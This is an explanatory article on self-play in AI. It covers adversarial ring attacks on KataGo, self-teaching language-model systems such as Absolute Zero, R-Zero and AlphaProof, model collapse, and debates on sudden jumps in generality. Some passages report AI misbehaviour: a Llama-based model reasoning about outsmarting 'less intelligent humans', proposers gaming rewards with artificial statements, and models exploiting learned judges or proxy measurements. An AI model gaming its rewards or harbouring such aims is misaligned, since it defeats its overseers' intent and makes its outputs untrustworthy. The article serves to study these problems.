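| Ring positions in practice (December 2023) | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in practice (December 2023) | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
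| Ring positions in practice (December 2023) | Giving KataGo a chance to sacrifice two stones needlessly | 512 | 91% |
| More positions in practice (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
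| Transformer network | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, especially when KataGo searched more, but none removed the weakness. People find the different rings nearly identical and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself never faces an opponent without the same blind spot. They could not rule out a more general problem with neural networks, and they thought training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work.

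KataGo's developers have since moved to transformer networks and reported in September 2026 that training was going well. There seem to be no published attacks on the new networks yet.

One proposed remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. The resulting programs were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

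These results weaken the claim that human knowledge of Go was unnecessary, since a novice can learn from a short explanation what KataGo missed in millions of games. But KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, and its users had studied it for years without finding the flaw.

### Playing alongside people

In Go, a strategy that no opponent can exploit is good against anyone. This isn't true when there are more than two players, or when the players gain by cooperating. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time, has both features. A program that has only played copies of itself may learn customs that human players don't share.

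Meta's Diplomacy researchers argued in 2022 that self-play without human data is not guaranteed to produce a program that plays well with people. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) illustrates their point with the Ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A purely self-interested player accepts any positive offer, so programs that train together learn to offer almost nothing. But people often refuse offers they find unfair. Suppose they accept $1 out of $10 one time in five, and $4 nine times in ten. Offering $1 then earns the proposer $1.80 on average and offering $4 earns $5.40, but a program that practiced only against self-interested copies of itself would not learn this.

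Language raises a similar problem. Programs that need to communicate only with each other can develop a code that suits the game better than English does. The same paper argues that even a program that starts with good English would probably drift from it.

### What made games favourable

Go has exact rules, so a computer can work out what follows from any move, but the rules of most jobs are partly unwritten, and they change. Even small changes can hurt a self-taught program's performance. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned simple card games by self-play. When an adversary could remove some of their available moves, the programs played much worse, and further training did not restore their performance.

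Practice in Go is also fast, and AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, and replied that humans still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in days. His reply is good where the obstacle is thinking, but much weaker where the learner has to wait for the world to respond, as in a drug trial or a school year, because a faster learner has to wait just as long.

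A finished game of Go has a clear winner, but the quality of a business plan or a history lesson is harder to establish because competent judges disagree and the consequences may take years to appear. A program that learns by playing itself also has an opponent that improves at the same rate and whose interests are exactly opposed to its own. Most work involves colleagues and customers, whose interests partly overlap with the worker's.

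Complete information seems to matter less. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players cannot see most of what their opponent is doing. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors and rewarded only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. But the game has all four of the other advantages, including a simulator that produces over 40 million frames a second on a single processor.

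Few jobs have all four of these features, though some have most of them. Mathematics and programming lack an opponent, but a computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests in seconds, under exact rules and with a clear result.

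## Can AI teach itself outside games?

Language models can practise mathematics and programming much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, because a computer can score their attempts. The basic method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known solution or runs tests on the model's code. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers.

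In a simple version, the model tries each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If a success earns a reward of 1 and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then strengthens the two successes in proportion to 0.75 and weakens the six failures in proportion to 0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the useful problems are those it can solve only some of the time.

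This method was the main source of the improved reasoning in OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025). It is only partly self-teaching. The model generates its own attempts, but people collect the problems and answers, and the model starts with what it learned from human writing. As the model improves, more of the problems become too easy, and someone has to find harder ones.

### A model that sets its own problems

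One way round this is to have the model write the problems as well. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Absolute Zero*. A single language model acts as a proposer, which invents short programming puzzles, and as a solver. Each puzzle has a program, an input and the output that the program produces, and the solver has to work out one of these from the others. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The system uses three kinds of puzzle:

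- Deduction: the solver gets the program and the input, 3, and predicts the output.
- Abduction: the solver gets the program and the output, 7, and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
- Induction: the solver gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

The proposer doesn't need to supply the answers, because Python runs each program and records the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. It starts with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It then adds each valid puzzle to a collection, and gives the proposer a few old puzzles with an instruction to write something different.

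The solver tries each new puzzle several times, and the proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is 1 − s, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. For a puzzle solved once in eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer. Both rewards adjust the same weights, so the model learns to set puzzles and solve them at the same time.

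The model improved at ordinary coding tests and, more surprisingly, at mathematics, which it had not practised. A version that started from a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code raised its average on six maths tests from 23.9 to 39.1. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-made problems. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

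Most of the gain came from learning to solve checked puzzles, and learning to choose better ones added a little. A 7-billion-weight general model scored 39.8 before training, 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to work from its instructions alone, and 46.8 with the full system. The team also recorded some worrying reasoning from a version built on Meta's Llama model, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

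"Zero" in the name means this phase of training used no human-made problems, but the model had already learned to read and write code from human text.

### Majority votes and simple games

A Python program can't check the answers to most questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without such a checker in *R-Zero*, which uses two copies of a model, a proposer that writes maths questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward when half of the ten answers match that answer. The solver trains only on questions where between three and seven answers match.

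A third system, *SPIRAL*, returned to games. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game, and rewarded it only for the result. The model then improved on tests of mathematics and general reasoning unrelated to the games. Training the model to copy 25,000 expert game records helped less, raising the average score to 39.7.

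| System | Source of the challenge | Check on the answer | Starting model | Average score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The same model | Python | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 to 50.4 (coding and maths) |
| R-Zero | A second copy of the model | Majority vote | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 to 49.1 (maths) |
| SPIRAL | The same model as opponent | Rules of the game | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 to 44.5 (maths and general reasoning) |

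The three sets of tests differ, so scores can't be compared across rows. All three systems began with small models that had received little or no training in reasoning, which left a lot of room for easy gains. When Liu and colleagues started from a Llama model that already followed instructions well, it gained only 2 points.

R-Zero's 4-billion-weight model improved for three rounds and then declined sharply, while the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one. As the questions became harder, the majority answers used as labels were wrong more often. GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged 79% of the labels correct in the first round and 63% in the third. Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline, though. In a separate check, the smallest model began to decline while about 71% of its labels were still correct, and the larger one kept improving with only 49% correct. Huang and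 colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduced the variety of the models' output.

Work in 2026 extended proposer–solver training to new kinds of task, each with some kind of outside check. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models to interpret images, using images drawn by code that a model writes. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that look up answers with a search tool, and *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the idea to planning problems that standard mathematical software can solve. In *SPADE* (2026), training takes place in synthetic environments that a computer can run.

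### AlphaProof

The system outside games most like AlphaGo Zero is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to prove mathematical statements. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At each point, Lean shows what is already known and what remains to be proved. AlphaProof makes a "move" by trying a tactic, a small command meant to advance the proof. Lean then either computes the new position or rejects the tactic.

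A neural network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search then explores the suggestions, much as AlphaGo Zero's search explores moves. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a goal into several parts that all need proof, so the search values the split goal by its hardest part. The program loses one point for every tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs.

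AlphaProof needed a vast supply of problems because mathematics, unlike Go, has no single starting position. A language model translated about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this mattered little because a mistranslated statement is still a definite claim, and the system could learn by proving or disproving it.

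AlphaProof was only partly self-taught. Before the main training, its network learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. The main training took the equivalent of 4,000 TPU chips running for 20 days.

AlphaProof can also train while working on a very hard problem. It generates many variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and practises on them. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for the best school students, it solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem. With this extra training, at 12,000 TPU-hours per problem, it solved 58.3%.

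At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, much longer than contestants get. AI systems have since worked on open research questions, and Genewein and colleagues list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, among the results of 2026.

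### Why long runs stall

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a proposer–solver system for much longer than earlier studies had, to test whether it could improve forever with a perfect checker for answers. The solver tried to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, and for each unsolved theorem a proposer wrote an easier, related one for practice.

Over many rounds, the proposer came to write long, artificial statements, and eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or". These were hard enough that the solver sometimes failed to prove them, so they earned the proposer a reward, but practising on them taught the solver little about the original theorems. Lean could check the proofs but could not assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

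To fix this, Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward became its difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. With this change the system kept improving for 200 rounds, and they estimate that it would eventually solve 7% more of the theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. The Guide also relied on human judgment, since the researchers read the output of a long trial run, noted what was wrong with the problems, and instructed the Guide to mark such problems down.

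They also report that their 7-billion-weight model solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights. That comparison favors the small model, which had eight attempts at each theorem in each of 200 rounds, up to 1,600 in all, and trained on its successes, while the large model had four attempts and no extra training. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is much more informative.

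Other studies found different reasons for stalling. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), problems can look varied while exercising the same few skills, or vary within one round and then recur in later ones. *DARC* (2026) attributes instability to training the proposer and solver together, because the proposer aims for problems the solver gets right half the time, and those problems change whenever the solver does.

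*Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that when the solver learned from agreement among its own answers, giving the proposer access to correct answers made training break down faster. One plausible explanation is that the proposer learns to find problems the solver gets wrong, and the solver then trains on its own mistakes. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) tries to choose better problems by measuring disagreement among three solvers, but it still takes its labels from a majority vote, so it could still train a solver on mistaken answers.

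### Does training add ability?

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned something new or only become more likely to do what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. It measures reliability when k is 1 and comes closer to measuring everything the model can solve when k is in the hundreds.

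Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
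| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, the original version of a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results. However, distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. Four members of the Absolute Zero team, including Zhao, also worked on this study.

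Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the untrained model had answered 25 of these correctly and had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Tests of code, which are very hard to pass by guessing, supported the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues note that other researchers have used random and even negative rewards to improve reasoning. Because a random reward contains no information about mathematics, this is a further reason to suspect that training often brings out existing ability.

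Longer training has produced different results. By the end of its training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search, a level its earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, spending computation on training also solved more theorems than spending it on repeated attempts by the original model. They found that one widely used algorithm performed badly because the model's answers became too alike, which would produce the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw. Their best ordinary method avoided this by training only on problems the model solved at most half the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its starting ability.

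So the 2025 result seems to reflect short training runs and particular algorithms rather than a general limit on reinforcement learning. The distinction is also one of degree. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. AlphaGo Zero began by playing Go at random, so it could in principle have produced any sequence of moves before training, but it still learned from training.

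Greater reliability can matter as much as new ability. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time will complete the task without an error about 12% of the time, compared with about 82% at 99% per step. A user also gets little benefit from a model that produces one good answer in 128 attempts if there is no checker to pick it out.

### Training on a model's own output

Language models have already learned from much of the good text people have written, and companies may run short of new text to train them on. Genewein and colleagues think AI could overcome this shortage fairly smoothly by training on data from its own activity, in simulations and in the real world. But a model that simply trains on its own writing tends to get worse, an effect known as model collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several studies of it, including one from 2024 by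 Shumailov and colleagues.

Part of the cause is random sampling. Suppose an expression appears in one of every thousand sentences a model writes, and the next model trains on a thousand of those sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. If that happens, the new model never learns it and can't pass it on. Over many generations, rare expressions disappear and common ones replace them. Mistakes can also accumulate, since each model learns the last one's errors as if they were correct.

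AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and did not collapse, because its search and the rules of Go gave the network new information in every round. A filter can do the same for a language model. If Lean or Python removes the wrong answers, the remaining ones are better on average than the model's original output. But a filter does not restore lost variety, and can reduce it further by removing unusual answers.

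Keeping the original human data in the mixture helps preserve variety, because rare expressions then have a chance to appear in every generation. In R-Zero's experiments, a mixture of self-made and human-labelled problems worked better than either alone, and training on self-made problems first and human-labelled ones second worked better still. Filtering also helped, even though it relied only on how much the model's answers agreed with each other. Without it, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

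Ding and Wang (2026) conclude in *Grounded Scaling* that the scarce resource for AI is independent evidence that text is true, not text itself, since models can write as much as anyone wants. The experiments fit this well. The systems that improved for longest, AlphaProof and the one with the Guide, used Lean to check every answer, while R-Zero, which relied only on its own votes, declined within a few rounds.

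### When nobody can check the answer

The futurist Ramez Naam considers three conditions ideal for AI learning: unlimited practice data, near-perfect checking, and work that takes place entirely in software. Formal mathematics and much of programming meet all three. Legal strategies and essays can't be scored reliably, so training has no signal to show which changes would improve the model.

Another model can provide the score, as in *J-Zero* (2026), which adds a judge to the proposer and solver. But training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including answers that only look good to the judge. Zhao and colleagues chose Python partly because learned judges can be exploited in this way. A judge that shares the solver's blind spots is also less able to correct them, much as a Go program that plays only copies of itself may never discover its own weaknesses. A judge can still be useful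 when recognizing good work is easier than producing it, as the Guide showed, though Lean still checked the proofs in that system.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a different source of feedback in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI should learn mainly by acting in the world and observing the results. For example, a fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. These measurements do not depend on what a human judge expects, so an AI could discover methods that no expert would have recommended. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea.

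Ding and Wang think that commerce could supply much of this feedback, since a payment either clears or fails and a shipment either arrives or doesn't. Their employer, Alibaba, runs online marketplaces and would benefit if they were right. They also point out that ordinary websites are unreliable places to learn. If each step of a six-step purchase returns a correct response 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds on the first attempt only 53% of the time, and at 80% this falls to 26%. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the AI does not retry, so it exaggerates the problem for a system that can notice an error and try again.

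A more serious difficulty is that real-world results arrive slowly. An AI tutor that learned from one exam result per student would need 4.9 million students to match the number of game results that AlphaGo Zero's smaller version got in three days, and those exam results would take months to arrive. Language models may need far fewer trials because they begin with so much knowledge, but each result would still take as long to arrive. Trial and error is also riskier with people, since a medical program can't be allowed to learn by prescribing the wrong drugs to patients.

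Real measurements can also mislead. A tutor can raise exam results by drilling past questions, and a user's heart rate may fall because of a new medicine rather than the exercise plan. Someone still has to decide which measurements represent a good education or good health, and a system very skilled at improving those measurements will find any way to do so without achieving what people wanted.

AI may not need a way to check its answers in every field if the skills it learns in checkable fields carry over to others. Two papers offer some evidence that they do. Training on coding puzzles improved models' mathematics in Absolute Zero, and training on simple games improved their general reasoning in SPIRAL. However, all of the tests had definite right answers, so the gains are little evidence that skills carry over to subjects in which experts disagree about what a good answer is.

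## How did AI move from single skills to general ability?

Practising puzzles or simple games can improve a model's mathematics, but general ability means transferring skills across a much wider range of tasks. For a long time humans were the only clear example, so people trying to predict how machines would become general began by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

### The argument from evolution

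Humans and chimpanzees diverged a few million years ago and, by Yudkowsky's figure, still share 95% of their genetic material. Human brains are up to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees make only simple tools. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in a mind's design can suddenly make it far more general, and that the same could happen in AI.

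In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says he doesn't think brain size explains much of the difference in intelligence between humans and their early ancestors. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an early ancestor's brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human one, evolution would probably have done so much sooner. He infers that most of the gain came from better algorithms for processing information.

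The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor the lower energy use and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. The equivalent in AI would be a better algorithm that makes it worth buying more computers.

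Yudkowsky bases his claim about generality on human evolution, arguing in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that natural selection shaped early human brains for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. The same kind of brain later mastered the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear power plant, although no ancestor had faced such problems. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he thinks the ability to learn all these subjects must have come together, from a few changes.

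Yudkowsky had suggested how this might work in a 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Modelling other minds may have helped our ancestors to model their own, which made language possible. Language led to politics, and politics rewarded people who could outwit their rivals. Each step made the next more likely, so steady selection could produce what looks like a jump. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom had to set off at least one more, on average, to keep the reaction going. At an average of 0.9994 the reaction would have died out, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. The reactor shows that a tiny change can have an enormous effect, but not that intelligence has a similar threshold. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was working from a single case.

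### Was it culture?

Hanson replied that the important factor was how innovations spread. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not acquire the improvements in the human brain. Among humans, new ideas spread by imitation and communication, which limits the advantage of whoever has them first. He asked why improvements in AI would stay with one system when most human inventions have not stayed with one group.

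Culture may also explain the leap. In the 1850s, Isaac Strain's party of explorers could not feed themselves in a Panamanian forest where the Cuna people had prospered for centuries. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Cuna, but nobody had taught them how to live there. In a 2007 experiment, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems with physical objects and far better at learning from others. If culture accounts for most of the gap, a human brain is not so much more powerful than a chimpanzee's, but it has access to what earlier generations worked out.

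A gain like the one humans made over other animals might happen only once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes conceptual understanding as a step from zero to one. For example, going from no understanding of evolution to modern biology was a greater change than any later refinement of biology is likely to be. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also argues that the human case doesn't imply a sudden leap in AI. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, and humans advanced quickly once they could pass knowledge on. AI training already stores what it learns in weights that developers can copy, so AI has no similar limit left to remove.

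Scholars of human evolution disagree about how much of human success culture explains. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a family of explanations in which humans have richer cultures mainly because individual humans evolved greater intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that judging a single human brain by the Moon landing overstates its power, since humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. But he doubts that humans have exhausted the gains from sharing knowledge. The printing press brought great benefits long after speech and writing, and AIs that could copy whole skills to one another might gain far more. He also concedes that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little could matter more than all later improvements.

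The cultural explanation also allows for a threshold, and so for an abrupt gain. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites experiments on how accurately skills pass from one person to another. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten learners in a row on average. At 95% it survives for about 20, and at 99% for about 100. A small improvement in memory or imitation could therefore have made culture much more valuable.

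### What was evolution selecting for?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. A chimpanzee gets little benefit from the abilities that let humans accumulate knowledge, and teaching others may help a group more than it helps the teacher. Natural selection also doesn't favor traits for their benefits to distant descendants. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology but that natural selection barely favored. AI developers deliberately look for whatever makes their systems more useful, so Christiano expected them to find such changes early and usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

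Yudkowsky objected that this removes a reason to expect a jump without giving a reason to expect smooth progress. The fact that developers select for different things than evolution did doesn't show how much ability each improvement will bring. He also thought that a nearly finished technology often has almost none of the finished one's effect. He noted that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first powered aeroplane were not just slower versions of it.

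Ngo found Christiano's reply plausible but far from conclusive. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that AI developers would keep finding every simple, powerful improvement. Researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised them. An idea found late may also have a larger effect, because more computing power is available by then.

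Ngo also worried that developers can't train directly for general intelligence. They train a system on tasks they can measure and hope the skills carry over, which is close to what happened in human evolution. But he noted that people can make up for what an AI lacks, so an AI with serious gaps can still be useful at work, whereas an animal with such gaps would probably die. This is a good reason to expect AI's economic usefulness to grow more smoothly than its ability.

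### A scaled-up primate brain

Neuroscience gives some evidence on whether the human brain has an unusual design. Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count brain cells by dissolving the tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the nuclei. In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), she reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size.

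Primates fit neurons into less space than many other mammals. According to the version of her paper in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as large, but a primate brain only 10 or 11 times as large. This helps to explain why a cow and a chimpanzee can have very different abilities even though both have brains of about 400 grams. It also explains how humans can surpass elephants, whose brains are two to three times as large as ours.

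The difference in neuron count between humans and other apes is fairly modest. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* puts the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 16 billion in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to those in the rest of the brain is not the highest among primates.

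If humans have the same kind of brain with about two and a half times as many cortical neurons, a modest increase in size may have had a large effect. That would count against Yudkowsky's view that most of the difference is in the algorithms, though the gain could still have been sudden. But cell counts don't show how the cells are connected, so two brains with the same counts could work quite differently.

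The table gives the prediction each explanation suggests for machines. Herculano-Houzel wrote about brains, so the last row extends her findings to machines.

| Why humans surpassed chimpanzees | What this suggests about machines |
|---|---|
| A small change in design made the brain far more general (Yudkowsky) | A modest change in an AI could suddenly make it capable across many subjects |
| Humans began to accumulate knowledge (Vinding, Pope) | An AI trained on that knowledge benefits from it at once, and should not expect a second leap of the same kind |
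| Evolution was not selecting for technology or science (Christiano) | AI becomes steadily more useful, because developers aim for usefulness |
| Humans have more neurons in a similar kind of brain (Herculano-Houzel) | A larger version of the same network could be much more capable |

### How machines became general

One early plan was to write down what people know. Since the 1980s the Cyc project has recorded facts and rules by hand in a logical language, and the company behind it now reports about 25 million of them. In 2008 Hanson thought this was promising, while Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Yudkowsky was clearly right about this, since the leading AI systems don't need anything from Cyc.

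General ability came from training large networks to predict text that people had written, not from self-play. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had not trained it specifically to summarise, but it would attempt a summary if a user put "TL;DR:" after an article, because people online often write a summary after those letters. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with a similar design and 175 billion weights. It could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the user's text, with no change to its weights.

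These models were broad but awkward to use. GPT-3 might respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. In 2022 OpenAI refined it using examples of good answers and people's rankings of its output. OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers that this network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a refined model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion. Developers also trained later models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

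This history fits parts of several predictions. Most of the growth in ability came with larger networks, more data and more computing power, as the comparison of brains might suggest. One basic design, the transformer, came to handle text, images and speech. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this in favor of Hanson, who had expected AI designs to become more alike as the field matured. Developers now routinely reuse one network's knowledge in another, although Yudkowsky had expected different AIs to have trouble sharing what they learned. Developers can even average the weights of two related image generators and get a sensible mixture.

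Yudkowsky has acknowledged part of this. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that progress had come from running AI on thousands of chips, and that he had overlooked this possibility when he argued with Hanson. He still thought self-improvement would matter later. He said he had always proposed it as a way for AI to go far beyond humans, not as the way it would first become general.

### Why next-word prediction teaches so much

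During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. The loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next. The loss is 2 if p is a quarter and 1 if p is a half. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a vast collection of text.

The collection includes court rulings, recipes, computer code and arguments between strangers, so a model needs very different kinds of knowledge to do well on the same simple score. Memorised phrases help with text that repeats, but they are not enough for less common text. A model that has never seen "4,817 + 2,694 =" will predict the answer much better if it can add. Keeping track of what each character knows and wants helps it predict the next line of a play.

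In a 2022 experiment with the board game Othello, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether prediction can produce this kind of understanding. They trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could work out the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network usually predicted moves that were legal there. So the network had built a model of the board because doing so helped it predict moves, although Othello is much simpler than the world that ordinary text describes.

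Prediction can also teach a model to learn from what it has just read. Suppose a document lists English words beside their French translations. After a few pairs, a reader who has noticed the pattern can predict the next French word. Training text has many patterns like this, so the model gets better at recognising a new task from a few examples. A self-taught Go program doesn't get this practice because its task never changes.

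A language model starts with a record of what people have learned over thousands of years, so it doesn't have to invent writing or rediscover algebra. But the record is uneven. People write much more about tax law than about how to carry a sofa downstairs, and some of what they write is wrong. Training a model to predict this text rewards it for reproducing common mistakes as well as facts, which is one reason the later training matters.

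### Did the abilities appear suddenly?

The average loss has fallen quite smoothly as models have grown. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to the amount of computation raised to the power of −0.05, as long as the model and its training data grew together. Ten times as much computation reduced the loss by about 11%. Genewein and colleagues write that relationships of this kind have predicted progress very well over a limited range, though simple versions fail in some cases.

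Abilities sometimes seemed to appear all at once. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in a 2022 paper and called them emergent abilities. Smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but scores rose sharply at around 13 billion weights. Nobody could have predicted the jump by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a mark only if all of them are correct. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The table shows how steady progress on single digits can look like a sudden gain on whole answers.

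| Chance of getting each digit right | Five-digit answer right | Ten-digit answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps in ability appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also made similar jumps appear in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

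The way tests are scored doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic found that small language models fairly suddenly develop a mechanism for spotting an earlier pattern in a text and continuing it. At about the same point in training, the models get much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. This is a real change inside the network, but it happens early in training and improves one broad skill without turning a narrow system into a general one.

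Strict scoring may also be the right choice for users. A bank can't use a sum with four correct digits out of five, and a program that almost runs is of little use. Gradual improvement in skill can therefore make AI suddenly useful for new tasks, which supports Yudkowsky's warning that steady technical progress doesn't guarantee steady effects.

The record so far supports Christiano's view on the larger question. Each generation of language models was somewhat more capable and useful than the last, and no single change took them from narrow to general. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Progress has still been fast, and they cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that it had sped up on many benchmarks in recent years.

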